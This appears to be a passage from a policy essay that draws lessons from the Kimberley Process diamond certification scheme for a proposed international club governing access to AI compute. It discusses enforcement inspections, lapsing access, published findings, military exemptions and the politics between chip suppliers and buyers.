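The Republic of Congo stayed in the KP in 2003 because it had issued the right regulations, and it kept certifying other countries' diamonds until inspectors looked for its mines. A compute club should check how a country enforces its AI rules before granting access. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes precedents in the Financial Action Task Force and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, which monitor countries and sometimes examine enforcement as well as laws.

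The inspectors would need their own data. IPIS points out that KP participants have no independent data to check the basis for one another's certificates, and governments that want buyers to trust their certificates tend to play down problems. Chip sellers have a similar conflict of interest when they audit their customers, so an auditor who earned nothing from the sales would be more credible. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company and one of its big customers, and could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had reportedly imported. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But according to Grunewald, two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

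The objection that inspections would keep the club small when it most needed members is weaker for compute than for diamonds. The KP admitted dozens of countries within months by checking paperwork, and its ban on trade with non-members had force because so many buyers were in member countries. With compute, a few supplier countries can withhold chips no matter how many buyers have joined.

Fairness is a bigger problem, since countries with few trained regulators would wait longest. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that regional bodies, under organisations such as the African Union or ASEAN, should verify compliance so that richer countries do not do all the judging. That would make inspections more acceptable but possibly also more lenient, since some of Zimbabwe's neighbours were its most loyal defenders in the KP.

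### Let access lapse

KP participants had the most influence over Zimbabwe while it could not export diamonds from Marange without their approval. A compute club could set a similar default by granting access for a fixed term that ends unless members decide to renew it. A government under suspicion would then have a reason to let inspectors in before the term ended.

Renewal by consensus would work very badly, because a single member could block it. If each of 60 members had an independent 2 per cent chance of objecting each year, a country that had done nothing wrong would have less than a 3 per cent chance of winning renewal three years in a row. Renewal would have to require only a majority vote, or happen automatically when inspectors reported no serious breach.

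Even then, buyers might refuse. One large AI data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Few investors would spend anything like that in a country that could lose its chip supply at the next annual review. Longer terms would reassure investors but weaken the threat of losing access. A club could give members with clean records terms of several years and doubtful cases shorter ones, much as the KP supervised Ghana's shipments without removing Ghana.

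A lapse would also leave the country's own chips running. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes revoking the licence to use compute, which would cover chips already delivered. Revocation could stop a private company if its government cooperated, but it would do little against the government itself unless the chips had a built-in lock that needed regular permission to open.

### Let inspectors publish what they find

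Russia used its veto to keep participants from discussing its diamonds. A compute club could prevent this by having a standing panel of inspectors decide whether a country had broken the rules and publish its reasons without any government's permission. Members would then decide what penalty, if any, to impose.

This would work better than trying to exclude the accused country's allies from a vote, because hardly any government would be impartial in a case against the United States or China. Nearly every government that wants advanced AI depends on American chips and may one day be able to get Chinese ones.

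The obvious weakness is that a finding does not stop a shipment. KP inspectors reported serious abuses in Zimbabwe in 2009 and asked for its trade to stop, yet Zimbabwe remained a member and could still export from its other mines. Governments would also fight over who sat on the panel, and much of the evidence about a secret data centre might come from intelligence agencies that would not let anyone publish it.

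A published finding would still be useful, because it would give a supplier willing to act a justification, and any supplier that kept selling would have to explain why. The KP's confidential reports on Congo and Zimbabwe put little public pressure on anyone until somebody leaked them.

### Count what governments do

Good Governance Africa's *Mining sector soft laws* reports the KP's claim that 99.8 per cent of diamonds are conflict-free. The figure is high partly because the definition of conflict diamonds covers rebels but not soldiers. Ziegler and Barnard (2024), in *The (Re-)Regulation of International Economic Relations*, argue that the scheme is falling behind modern challenges.

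Some plans for AI have a similar gap. The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose would not cover systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes. Harack defends the focus on civilian AI partly on the grounds that it appears to be ahead of military AI. That may well be true, but the exemption would give a government a reason to move its riskiest project into the defence ministry, where the rules would no longer apply.

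But including military projects might be worse if it kept the United States and China out. Neither is likely to let foreign inspectors into its weapons laboratories. A club could reduce this problem by defining violations by the act rather than by who commits it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that does this by barring members from using their most advanced chips for excessively risky training runs. If even that went too far, the founders could at least prohibit undeclared data centres and the resale of chips to excluded countries. Outsiders can often detect these from power use or trade records without learning what the military is building.

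A scheme that enforces AI rules through access to compute would need to settle its definition of what it covers at the start. Kimberley Process participants have been trying to widen their definition of conflict diamonds since 2012, but every attempt has failed, so the narrow definition remains in force.

### Plan for the member too large to exclude

Russia mines about 30 per cent of the world's diamonds, and many buyers would not give them up. Compute is far more concentrated. The United States holds most of the world's AI chips and designs the leading ones, and Taiwan makes them. A club could not exclude either without losing its own supply of chips.

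China's case is different, because suppliers can refuse it chips and already do. But according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. And Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that the decision to sell China H200 chips did not appear to be slowing its effort to replace American technology. The United States therefore cannot count on either refusing or restoring access to change China's behaviour.

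The founders would do better to agree in advance on measures that do not depend on expulsion. For example, a finding against a major power could trigger extra inspections, or release other members from certain limits until that power complied. The founders could also specify when members may impose their own restrictions, so members would not have to improvise as the G7 did after 2022.

Smaller countries would rightly call this a double standard. Singapore could lose access to chips for an offence that led only to an extra inspection for the United States. A club could reduce the difference by applying the same findings and publicity to everyone, but it could not remove it, because the penalties depend on how much a country needs the other members and how much they need it. Extra inspections would also need the major power's cooperation. If it refused, the other members could not tell whether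 it was hiding something or just objected to being inspected.

### Would suppliers and buyers join the same club?

The United States is unlikely to let other countries vote on whether it must sell chips. American officials treat its chip export controls as a matter of national security, and some American companies want to preserve the country's lead in AI. Anthropic, for example, which would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, argues that democracies must lead. A vote that could force sales to China would defeat that purpose.

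It is easier to imagine a narrower promise, in which suppliers could still refuse any buyer but would agree not to sell to a country that the inspectors had found in serious breach. The United States would lose some sales but little control, and in return the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments might apply the same rule. The United States would probably hesitate most over having to stop sales to a country whose government was friendly but had broken the rules.

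Buyers would get much less from such a deal, because a supplier could still refuse them for reasons unrelated to safety. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule illustrates this risk. Its top tier included only 10 of the EU's 27 member states, while Poland and Luxembourg were among some 120 countries in the middle tier, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In March 2026 the press reported another American draft, which would have tied licences to the size of a purchase. Officials withdrew it before publication, according to an analysis from Fudan University. Governments outside the United States had no vote on either the rule or the draft.

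Diamond producers have made similar complaints about the Western bans on Russian stones. The diamond trader Martin Rapaport called the EU's rules "an attempt to grab power" for Belgium at the expense of producers, manufacturers and consumers. He has a commercial interest, but African governments also resented having to follow rules they had not helped to write. They at least had a veto in the KP, which gave them a reason to stay even when meetings went badly.

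Many buyers would join a compute club because they want the chips and have nowhere else to get them, but they might leave once China could supply them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that adoption limits governance through hardware more than technical feasibility does. To keep buyers in the club, suppliers would have to offer them something reliable, such as guaranteed deliveries to any member that passes inspection, and a right to appeal to someone other than the supplier.

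Some buyers can bargain for a vote in the club. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but the Carnegie Endowment warns that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly constrain construction there. A country with spare electricity and quick permits could include a vote among its conditions for hosting the next data centres.
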